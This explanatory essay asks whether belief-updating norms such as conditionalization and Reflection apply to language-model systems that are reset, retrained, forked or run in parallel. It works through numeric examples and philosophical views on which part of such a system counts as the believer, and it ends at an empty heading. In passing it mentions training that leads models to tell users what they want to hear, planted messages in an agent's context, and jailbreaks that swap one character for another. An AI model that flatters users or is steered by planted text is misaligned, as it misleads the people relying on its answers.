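# Do belief-updating norms apply to AI systems that are reset, retrained or copied?

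## What do the belief-updating norms say, and what do they assume?

Belief-updating norms are principles for how a rational believer's opinions should change over time. The two main ones, conditionalization and Reflection, come from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probabilities to measure degrees of belief. Conditionalization relates a believer's opinions after learning something to the opinions they held before, while Reflection relates their present opinions to the ones they expect to hold later.

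Philosophers developed both norms with people in mind, and a person who goes to bed on Monday usually wakes up on Tuesday with most of Monday's memories. Systems built on language models (programs that produce text in response to text) don't necessarily have this continuity. Operators erase the text a model has been working from, alter the model by training it further, and start many runs from a single state.

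Suppose a chatbot rates a claim 90% likely on Monday and 20% likely on Tuesday, with no new information in between. It may have broken a norm that applies to it, or perhaps no norm connects the two answers because no single believer gave both. In either case, someone may be answerable for the conflict, most obviously the company that offers both answers under one name. Whether a norm applies is a separate question from whether a system meets it, and from who is answerable when successive states conflict.

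### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A prior is the set of credences a believer holds before taking a body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the set that results. The posterior from one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next.

A synchronic norm is a requirement on how attitudes held at one time fit together. The standard synchronic norm for credences requires them to obey the probability axioms: no credence falls below 0, a proposition that has to be true gets 1, and when A and B cannot both hold, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two. A person who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain breaks this norm, whatever she thought yesterday. A diachronic norm is a requirement on how attitudes held at different times fit together. *Don't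 Stop Believing*, a philosophical defense of diachronic norms, describes the classical Bayesian picture as having one norm of each type, the probability axioms at a time and conditionalization across time.

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, writes P0 for the believer's credences before learning E and P1 for the credences after learning E and nothing stronger. Conditionalization is then the requirement that, for every proposition H,

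P1(H) = P0(H | E)

The right-hand side is the old credence in H given E, which is P0(H and E) divided by P0(E). The words "nothing stronger" matter because a believer who learns both that a test came back positive and that the laboratory mixed up the samples should use the old credence given both facts.

For example, a believer might give a hypothesis H a prior of 0.3 and plan to run a test that comes back positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Before the test, the believer divides their credence among four possibilities.

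| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| H false | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If the test is positive, the believer sets the "negative" column to 0 and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The new credence in H is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.632. If the test is negative, it is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.097. Conditionalization only rules out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and keeps the proportions among the rest. Before a positive result, "H and positive" was 12/7 times as likely as "not H and positive", so afterwards H is 12/7 times as likely as not H.

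### Reflection and the martingale property

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection in 1984. In the same notation it is the requirement that

P0(H | P1(H) = r) = r

Under the Reflection principle, a person's current credence in H, given that her future credence in H will be r, should be r. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) describes believers who satisfy this principle as treating their future selves as experts, much as a person might defer to a weather forecast she has not yet seen.

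The believer in the medical-style test above satisfies Reflection automatically. She knows that her credence in H will end at 0.632 if and only if the result is positive. So supposing that her future credence will be 0.632 means supposing a positive result, and her current credence in H given a positive result is already 0.632.

The two possible posteriors also have an average. Weighted by how likely the believer thinks each result is, it comes to

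0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3

which is the credence she started with. This is the martingale property: the average of the credences one expects to hold later equals the credence held now. (In probability theory a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.) It holds for any number of possible results, so long as exactly one of them will occur and the believer is sure of conditionalizing on it. Multiplying each posterior P0(H | E) by its weight P0(E) gives P0(H and E), and adding these up over all the results gives back P0(H).

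A believer can satisfy the property and still expect her mind to change. In the example, her credence is certain to change and more likely to fall than rise, but the fall would be about 0.203 and the rise about 0.332, so the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. She cannot, however, expect her credence to change on average. If she thought that tomorrow's credence would on average be 0.4, and trusted whatever would cause the change, she would have no reason to stay at 0.3 today.

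Reflection entails the martingale property, as Briggs notes, but the converse fails. A believer might have a credence of 0.3 in H and know that a fair coin toss, unrelated to H, will decide which of two pills she takes. One pill will leave her with a credence of 0.6 in H and the other with 0. Her expected future credence equals her present credence, so she satisfies the martingale property. But on the supposition that she will end at 0.6, she still gives H only 0.3, because the pill is no evidence about H. She therefore violates Reflection, though few would blame her. Cases like this, along with expected forgetting, are among the counterexamples that led Briggs to restrict Reflection to believers who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence.

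Philosophers have also defended both norms with betting arguments, which derive a guaranteed loss from a violation.

### What the norms take for granted

The formulas are short partly because so much stays outside them. Five assumptions matter for AI systems.

Conditionalization assumes that the earlier credences, P0, and the later ones, P1, belong to the same individual. Hedden shows why this matters with a science-fiction case. A woman, Pre, steps into a teletransporter, which scans and destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty and Righty. Lefty then learns something new. If Lefty is Pre, conditionalization ties Lefty's new credences to Pre's old ones. If Lefty is someone else, it doesn't, and Lefty may start from any rationally permissible prior and apply it to all the evidence now available. So one would have to settle a dispute about personal identity before knowing what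 Lefty should believe. Hedden finds this implausible and concludes that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they concern a person's states at a single time. On this time-slice view, one's own states at other times count like other people's.

Under conditionalization, evidence only accumulates, because learning E raises the believer's credence in E to 1 and no later conditionalization can lower it. *Don't Stop Believing* notes that, as a result, whatever one rationally learns one can never rationally unlearn, and concedes that this is a strong and controversial constraint. It amounts to perfect recall, which means never forgetting anything one has learned or done. Suppose the believer in the example takes a second, equally accurate test, independent of the first, and both results are positive. Her credence in H should be about 0.873. If she has lost all trace of the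 first result and starts again from 0.3, the second result raises her credence only to 0.632.

Conditionalization allows for changes in credence produced by new evidence, but not for changes produced by a pill or a blow to the head. *Don't Stop Believing* gives a general form of this idea, "diachronic evidentialism", on which a believer should change her epistemic state only by updating on new evidence. In the betting argument for conditionalization, Briggs also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and that the believer is never wrong about which one she has received.

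The norms assume that each state has one successor, since each formula contains only one P1. After the teletransporter there are two candidates for P1. If Lefty sees a positive result and Righty sees a negative one from a separate test, their credences in H are 0.632 and 0.097. Before the split, Pre could not simply use "my future credence in H" in Reflection, because the phrase would not pick out one number.

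The norms assume that the believer knows who she is and what time it is. Self-locating beliefs, which are about who, where or when one is, fit badly into the standard formalism, which treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, or claims about how things are overall. Someone who looks at a clock and becomes certain that it is noon should be certain an hour later that it is not, but conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Reflection also requires self-location, because a believer can defer to a future credence only if she can identify it as her own and as later. Briggs adds the assumption that the believer is certain what her present credences are.

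### Weights, context and instances

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to any text. The context is the text the model is given at a particular moment, including the conversation so far, the results of any tools it has used, and notes. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the context from the large corpus used in training and compares it to a "working memory".

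A model can get information through training or through its context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the training cutoff of a model released on September 1, 2026, so that model can get news from August only through its context.

The context has a limit, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives the limit as 1 million tokens for the newest models in ordinary chat and 200,000 tokens (about 500 pages) for models it does not list. At that rate, a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, even within the limit.

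An instance is one running use of a model with its own context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which other programs call the model, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, though it offers to store a conversation and supply it automatically. Strictly counted, then, each request starts a new instance, which may be much briefer than the conversation a user sees. A conversation is a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

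Even here, the assumption of a single continuing believer needs support. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the earlier replies in a transcript, so those replies may not come from Claude. An instance may therefore continue a conversation that no earlier instance took part in.

### Resets, retraining and copies

A reset erases or replaces the context but leaves the weights unchanged. The clearest case is a new session. Every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

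Other resets are partial. In compaction, a summary replaces older text. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a default trigger of 150,000 tokens, at which the model generates a summary. On later requests, the interface drops every message before that summary. By default, the model is instructed to include whatever would help in continuing the task, including its state, the next steps and what the model has learned. Such a summary can keep a conclusion ("H is probably true, about 0.63") but lose the test result behind it. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a compressed item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" but is encrypted and not intended for people to read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a narrower operation that clears the oldest tool results first and replaces each with placeholder text. The placeholder shows a later instance that something is missing, but not what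 it was.

A record can survive when the model's context is erased. On its paid plans, Anthropic keeps the full history of a chat after summarizing the early part, so the model can still refer to it. Developers can also provide memory files, which the model writes in one session and reads in another. In the built-in instruction for the *Memory tool*, Anthropic warns the model that its context window "might be reset at any moment" and that it may lose any progress it has not recorded. The files are selective, and the model can rewrite or delete them. The developer's application controls the storage, and Anthropic advises developers to remove files that have not been used for a long time. In Claude Code, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes load at the start of a session.

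A reset most directly puts in doubt the assumption that evidence only accumulates. The assumption that an agent knows the time is also in doubt, because Anthropic lets developers resume a saved session with its full context, and the restored text may not show how long the gap lasted.

Retraining is any change to a model's weights, whether by further training or direct editing. A reset affects the thread in which it happens, whereas retraining changes how the model responds to every later context. Training a new model from scratch is different from retraining, although the new model may keep the old product name. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists knowledge cutoffs of May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and May 2026 for Opus 5, and the older model was still available alongside the newer one. A shared name and a later cutoff do not establish that one model's weights were derived from the other's.

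Retraining puts in doubt the assumption that a change in credence comes from learning. Training on an accurate report of a test could raise a model's credence in H, if it has credences, and so could training that rewards the answer "H is true". Both change the weights, but only the first involves evidence about H. Retraining also reopens the question of whether the earlier and later believer are the same, because it changes the weights, which govern how the system responds to evidence.

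Copies are instances started from the same weights and the same context. Developer software routinely lets users make them. In Anthropic's tools, a developer can "fork" a session, which creates a new session with a copy of the original's history and leaves the original unchanged. The two can then diverge. OpenAI's interface similarly lets a developer branch a new conversation from an earlier response. The copies may not be fully separate. An Anthropic fork duplicates the conversation but not the files on the computer, so an edit by one copy is visible to any other session working in the same directory.

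Parallel instances are instances of one model that run at the same time, whether or not their contexts match. Two people asking Claude unrelated questions at the same moment are using parallel instances, not copies. Parallel instances can exchange information. For example, Claude Code keeps one directory of automatic notes for each code repository. Sessions in separate working versions of that repository share the directory, so one instance's notes may appear in another's context.

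Copying casts doubt on the assumption that each state has one successor, since both copies continue the same history after a fork. It can also leave a system uncertain who it is. The two contexts can be identical word for word at the moment of the fork, and then neither copy can tell from the text whether it is the original or the branch.

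## Are language models subject to updating norms at all?

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that whether norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on the model and the norm. They think that synchronic norms, which govern the beliefs held at a single time, apply to some models, but that conditionalization, a norm for updating beliefs on new evidence, does not yet apply to language models. They call things that are not subject to norms of rationality "arational". A toaster that burns the bread is arational, whereas a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she breaks a norm that applies to her.

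Hofweber and colleagues use "rational" to describe an AI system whose internal states, the ones behind its behavior, fit together as they should. This is narrower than the sense in which people sometimes call a system rational simply because it does what it is supposed to do. Norms of rationality in the narrower sense apply to a model only if it has the right states, which for conditionalization means beliefs that come in degrees.

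### Truth as the standard for belief

Carrying information is not enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models go further and represent the world, and they ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. In their view, belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but believing it would be defective even if it made her more confident in the kitchen.

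Their argument about models has four steps.

1. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. An internal state of the resulting model does its job if it helps to predict that text.
2. A false representation can do this job. A simplified and inaccurate picture of the world might even be the most efficient way to predict the text.
3. Truth is therefore not the standard of correctness for these states, and a model with no further training generally has no beliefs.
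4. Further training can add the standard. Human raters score a model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to produce responses that score higher. If the raters reward truthfulness, the internal states acquire the function of being truthful and can become beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues also allow that a model could come to have beliefs in two other ways. Developers could connect it to the world through a camera or train it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns what the model's states are supposed to do.

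A model's training objective may not determine whether its states have truth as a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that humans are partly products of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains. A model trained only to predict text might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard. But they would need to explain why human beliefs have truth as their standard if natural selection only rewarded reproduction.

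It is also unclear how often further training aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same training as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a contrary argument that training on human preferences selects internal states because they help produce factually accurate outputs. If having beliefs depends on what developers rewarded, a model may have beliefs about some subjects but not others. For example, a model rewarded for correct arithmetic and for flattering verdicts on users' poems might have beliefs about arithmetic but not about the poems.

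### A model's credence

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences concern propositions. To get from one to the other, Hofweber and colleagues consider how the model would answer the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to p, such as "yes" and "sure", and all those that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

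The division removes replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address it. For example, a model might respond to a question and its negation as follows.

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that p? | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Is it the case that not p? | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

The two credences sum to 1.1, so they violate the probability axioms. The definition allows this because it is meant to identify the credences a model has, whether or not they are rational.

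Hofweber and colleagues argue that the axioms apply because violating them makes credences less accurate. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). The credences in the table score 0.05 if p is true and 1.45 if p is false. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 would score 0.045 if p is true and 1.445 if p is false, which is more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that violate the axioms, some credences that obey them are more accurate whatever the facts are. For credences that obey the axioms, no alternative is more accurate in every case.

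The proof does not depend on the believer being human, but the argument assumes that the believer aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues therefore apply it to models tuned for truthfulness. Pre-training text is full of contradictions, so a model that had only learned to reproduce it might assign values above 0.5 to both p and not-p and still reproduce the text well.

This makes it hard to tell whether a tuned model meets the norm. A model that contradicts itself may be incoherent, or it may be accurately modeling incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two explanations by training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

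### Doubts about measuring credences

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. That suggests the model has information about truth, but not that it has degrees of belief. Conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief, so it would not apply to a model that lacks them.

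Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would measure a language model's credences, if it had any. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the model picks its words partly at random, so it might report a different number on another run. Researchers can instead ask a question 100 times and count how often the model gives each answer, but the counts depend partly on settings the user controls.

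Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens over unlikely ones. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model is four times as likely to answer "yes" as "no", which is a credence of 0.8 if only those two answers count. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes "yes" 16 times as likely and raises the credence to about 0.94, while raising it to 2 lowers the credence to about 0.67, even though the weights and context stay the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but they still see no established mechanism that would make the distribution of answers reflect the model's credences.

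Keeling and Street also consider the ratio that Hofweber and colleagues use, but reject it because it ignores answers like "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the proposition without plainly assenting or dissenting. Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out deliberately, to keep a model's belief in p separate from its comments on its own confidence. But a model that answers "probably not" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.09 and "no" with 0.01 would then have a credence of 0.9 in p, even though it would usually say that p is probably false. An adequate measure would have to include the hedged answers, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

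A model can also give different probabilities for two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..." Hofweber and colleagues fix one wording, but Keeling and Street consider any such choice arbitrary.

This is a serious problem for updating norms, which compare credences at two times. If a chatbot's answers differ between Monday and Tuesday, a change in the question's wording may explain part of the difference. A fair test must keep the wording, the temperature and the method the same. Even then, the ratio only measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they accept that it would fail for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

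### Do models receive evidence?

Conditionalization applies only where something counts as learning. Hofweber and colleagues argue it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Humans get evidence by observing the world or communicating with other people, while language models by themselves have no perception. In their view, training a model on comic-book pictures would not change this, because the pictures are not properly connected to the world.

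Their other reason concerns changes to the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model to adopt a belief or edit the belief directly, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as an outside intervention rather than a rational response by the model. They add that synchronic norms still apply to the resulting state, however it came about. Whether any retraining should be treated as learning is a separate question, and it does not affect models that take in information while their weights stay fixed.

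The argument about evidence looks weak when applied to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that write programs, test them and change their plans when something fails. The test result in an agent's context depends on how the program behaved, so an agent reading it is much like a person reading a thermometer.

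Suppose the believer in the earlier example of conditionalization is such an agent, H is the claim that its program contains a certain bug, and the positive result is a failed test. After the test fails, the agent's credence in H should rise from 0.3 to 0.632. We can extend the ratio of assent to dissent to this case by asking the model about the bug twice, once after a context without the test result and once after a context with it. The result comes from outside, but the model's own processing turns it into a new credence, a step that an engineer bypasses by editing the weights.

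Hofweber and colleagues' account of belief also counts against their position on evidence. They say a suitable camera could give a model beliefs by making its internal states responsive to the world. But when they discuss updating, they treat a camera as a possible future addition that researchers would first need to understand better. If an input is reliable enough to turn a representation into a belief, it is hard to see why it could not also be evidence. They also count communication as a source of evidence for humans, and a user's message is a form of communication.

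It is still hard to say what an agent has learned. When the words "test failed" appear in its context, it might learn that the test failed, or only that its context contains those words. Developers can write any part of a transcript, and some of the text is the model's own earlier output. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted the failure message regardless of what the program does. The message then has a probability of 0.82 rather than 0.8 if the bug is there, and 0.28 rather than 0.2 if it isn't, so the agent's credence should rise only to about 0.557. Anyone checking whether the agent updated correctly therefore has to decide what its evidence was. The same problem arises for people, since philosophers dispute whether perception gives us evidence about the world itself or only about how it appears. Agents are still subject to the norm, but their evidence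 has to be specified carefully.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that people have a belief only if they are obliged to revise it when they meet strong counterevidence, and that they can be obliged to do only what they can do. On this view, a model that could not learn after training would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from their context. They distinguish the representations stored in a model's weights from the temporary ones that occur in its activity as it processes a text. The temporary ones change in response to evidence during use, but the stored ones don't, so Helton's argument might still show that the stored ones are not beliefs.

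Herrmann and Levinstein say it may be reasonable to expect some coherence over time while a model processes a single prompt or conversation, but they hesitate to expect it across changes to the weights. The case for applying updating norms is therefore strongest within that span. How well models meet the norms there is an empirical question.

### Evidence for beliefs inside models

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but they can't pay a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing. It should be uniform, so that one decoding method works across subjects. And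 the model should use it to produce its output.

Existing methods have trouble meeting these criteria. Other researchers had trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanied truth in simple sentences, rather than truth itself.

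Uniformity is especially important for updating because conditionalization connects credences about different subjects. In the bug example, it connects a credence about a program with credences about a test result. If a model encoded truth differently for each subject, a probe that worked for one might be useless for the other, and researchers could not check whether the two were properly related. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the pattern that separated truth from falsehood seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. But they regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, and better decoding methods might show that models meet it. A model that failed to meet it could still track the truth piecemeal.

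A representation can meet the four criteria to varying degrees. This complicates the distinction between the arational and the irrational, because coherence is both a norm for beliefs and part of what makes something a belief. A system has to be fairly coherent to be irrational, and a model whose answers conflicted at every turn would hardly have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether coherence over time should also be a condition for belief. If it were, a model whose credences changed at random would not be subject to the updating norms, and so could not break them.

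Goldstein and Levinstein argue more firmly that language models have internal representations. They survey five conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including that internal states carry information, affect behavior and mirror the structure of what they represent, and argue that language models satisfy all five. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

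They also cite work on small artificial worlds that bears on Keeling and Street's worry about degrees of confidence. Researchers trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the models' internal activity encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Such an encoding is close to a credence, but the finding does not show that a commercial chatbot has credences about ordinary claims.

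Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, which they take to require stable dispositions to act. It is natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs about the code and plans to fix it, but users set the agents' goals, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. One possible response is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This would explain the differences between sessions but weaken the case for norms that apply across sessions.

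Others are less hesitant, including the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, models plainly answer questions, and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Millière and Buckner also describe a compromise from David Chalmers, who proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes" that resemble human beliefs in some respects but not all.

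### If the states only work like beliefs

If Chalmers's compromise is right, models have states that guide their output and respond to information but fall short of belief. The mathematics of the norms would still apply to those states. A weather program that assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has no beliefs, but forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate whether or not it rained, so the people who run the program have a reason to fix it.

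The same holds for updating. In the bug example, an agent that ignored the test and stayed at 0.3 would have an expected Brier score of 0.21 for that proposition. If it conditionalized, moving to 0.632 after a failure and 0.097 after a pass, its expected score would be about 0.143. No other response to the test has a lower expected score, given the agent's initial probabilities. A developer who wants accurate answers and trusts those probabilities therefore has a reason to build a system that conditionalizes, whether or not the system has beliefs.

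Whether a model has beliefs affects what a violation means. If it does, failing to update properly may be irrational on its part. If it only has belief-like states, the failure is a product defect, and any criticism should go to the people who built or deployed the product. The questions about resets, retraining and copies make sense on either view, provided "credence" means whatever state functions as a degree of belief.

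What a model says might also have to be coherent, whatever its internal states are like. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), asserting a proposition creates "epistemic obligations", meaning that whoever asserts it cannot consistently deny it or certain propositions that follow from it. A chatbot that asserts a claim in one conversation and denies it in another would violate such an obligation only if the same speaker is responsible for both conversations.

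## Which part of an AI system is the believer?

Suppose Ana tells an office assistant built on a language model that the budget meeting is on Monday. In a separate conversation, Ben tells the same assistant that it is on Tuesday. Neither conversation has access to the other, so when asked, the assistant tells Ana Monday and Ben Tuesday. Whether this breaks a norm depends on whether a single believer holds both beliefs.

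Suppose the meeting must be on one of the two days, the assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 in Monday, and Ana and Ben each name the right day 90% of the time, independently of each other. A believer who has heard only from Ana should have a credence of 0.9 in Monday, and one who has heard only from Ben should have a credence of 0.1. A believer who has heard from both should have a credence of 0.5, because the reports cancel out.

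In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind, and call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who treats a model's mental states as a useful fiction. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what users talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he sets five conditions for identifying it. It should do the actual processing of inputs and outputs, persist through a conversation, appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

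### The model and the hardware

The model is the abstract mathematical function that its architecture and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that users talk to the model. An abstract function need not exist anywhere in the world, it does not change during a conversation, and even when computers run it, its behavior varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it.

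The most important point for updating is that Ana's message doesn't change the weights. The weights determine which credence results from each context, such as 0.9 after Ana's message and 0.1 after Ben's. This makes the model more like a rule for forming credences than a believer, and a rule can give different results for different inputs without contradicting itself.

If the model were the believer, it would have received both reports, so the norms would require it to have a credence of 0.5 in both conversations. It would have to tell Ana that the day is uncertain, because of a message that is not available in her conversation. In every conversation, it would also have to take into account everything that any user had ever told it. No system that keeps its users' conversations separate could comply, and few users would want it to.

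A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model over some period. Unlike the abstract model, it exists in the world and changes as it works. But one conversation can pass through several machines, and one machine can process many conversations at once. If Ana's and Ben's conversations shared a machine, a single believer would have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in the same proposition. If Ana's next message went to a different machine, a new believer would read it, and conditionalization would not connect its credence to the earlier believer's. So whether the assistant was irrational would depend on how its messages were assigned to machines.

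### Virtual instances and threads

A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of which machines run it. It lasts through all the requests in that conversation, as long as the model stays the same. Chalmers prefers the thread, which also continues when the conversation passes from one model to another. Some services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model, and he wants the user to be talking to the same thing throughout.

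On either view, Ana and Ben are talking to different believers. One should have a credence of 0.9 in Monday and the other 0.1, and neither is inconsistent. A reset ends the believer, so if Ana clears her conversation and asks for the date again, a new believer starts at 0.5. It breaks no diachronic norm, because it never received her earlier messages.

The two views disagree when the model changes. Suppose Ana's conversation moves to a second model that gives such messages less weight and assigns Monday a credence of only 0.8. If the believer is the thread, its credence has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 without any new evidence, which violates conditionalization. If the believer is the virtual instance, a second believer has formed its own opinion from the same transcript.

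The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both views. He argues that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, connected to the next only by a textual record. He thinks this is too little for a lasting subject, and that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. In reply, Beckmann and Butlin describe how models carry information forward. For each token, the model computes and stores two sets of numbers. One works like an index entry, and the other holds the content. When the model processes a later token, it finds the index entries that match and uses the content stored with them. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading systems, a prediction made after 100 tokens uses 64,000 connections to this stored content, each carrying 128 numbers.

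The number of connections does not show that anything like a belief persists. Better evidence comes from researchers who asked Claude to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". They found that an internal representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Something like an intention therefore lasted from one token to the next without appearing in the text.

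Beckmann and Butlin use the same mechanism to argue against threads. A model cannot use another model's stored numbers, so a model that takes over a conversation has to process the transcript again and produce its own. If it took over halfway through the line, it might plan to end with "habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation that switches from one model to another contains successive minds.

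This argument is weaker for the date of a meeting than for an unwritten rhyme. Even without a change of model, a service that moves a conversation to another machine usually recomputes the stored numbers, because transferring them takes a lot of resources. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the virtual instance can survive this, since the same model reading the same text reproduces nearly the same states. Continuity then depends on how well the earlier states are reproduced, which is a matter of degree. Ana's message is in the transcript, so any competent model will recover the date. A change of model may lose the exact credence, along with any opinion the first model formed but never wrote down.

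### Characters

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think that Birch looks for the mind in the wrong place. They identify the believer with the character, the person-like thing that appears to have stable traits and opinions. The character, they say, emerges from the interaction between the user and one or more models, rather than existing inside the model.

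The argument relies on interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this theory, something has mental states if attributing them to it lets us predict its behavior more efficiently, accurately and reliably than a lower-level description would. If we say that Ana's assistant believes the meeting is on Monday, we can predict that it will draft the reminder for Monday and warn her about a lunch planned for the same hour. In practice, nobody could predict this from the numbers inside the model.

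Keeling and Street test the idea on two other cases. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two people asked to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them, whereas an assistant's replies do correct a user's expectations. In the second case, two people play a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps predict the game, but her player's own beliefs and intentions predict it at least as well, so there is no need to posit a second mind. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with an assistant has no equivalent of the player. They cite early evidence that a trained model's output makes little psychological sense outside dialogues between a user and an assistant.

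Keeling and Street's argument is conditional on interpretationism, which they do not try to show is true. Someone who thinks that a belief requires a suitable representation inside the system will still ask which system contains that representation, and the candidates will again be the virtual instance and the thread.

If the character is the believer, it can survive a change of model. Keeling and Street compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role passed from one man to the next. The character continues as long as the new model can represent its psychology and act accordingly. The unexplained fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would then be a fault in one believer, as on the thread view. But the character can end in the middle of a thread. Keeling and Street allow that a character's personality can change gradually, but suggest that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a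 model's restrictions, may replace one character with another. The new character could read Ana's message in the transcript, but conditionalization would not require it to update from the old character's credence.

A character might also survive a reset. Keeling and Street's standard for continuity within a conversation is a chain of causally connected mental states. If the assistant saves a note of the Monday date and reads it in a later session, its new state depends on the earlier one. If that makes it the same character, its credence in Monday should still be 0.9. If Ben's conversation adds a note to the same file, a character that reads both should move to 0.5. But Keeling and Street also hold that a character exists only when a particular conversation brings it about, so it is unclear whether the later session continues the old character or creates a similar one.

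### Personas inside the model

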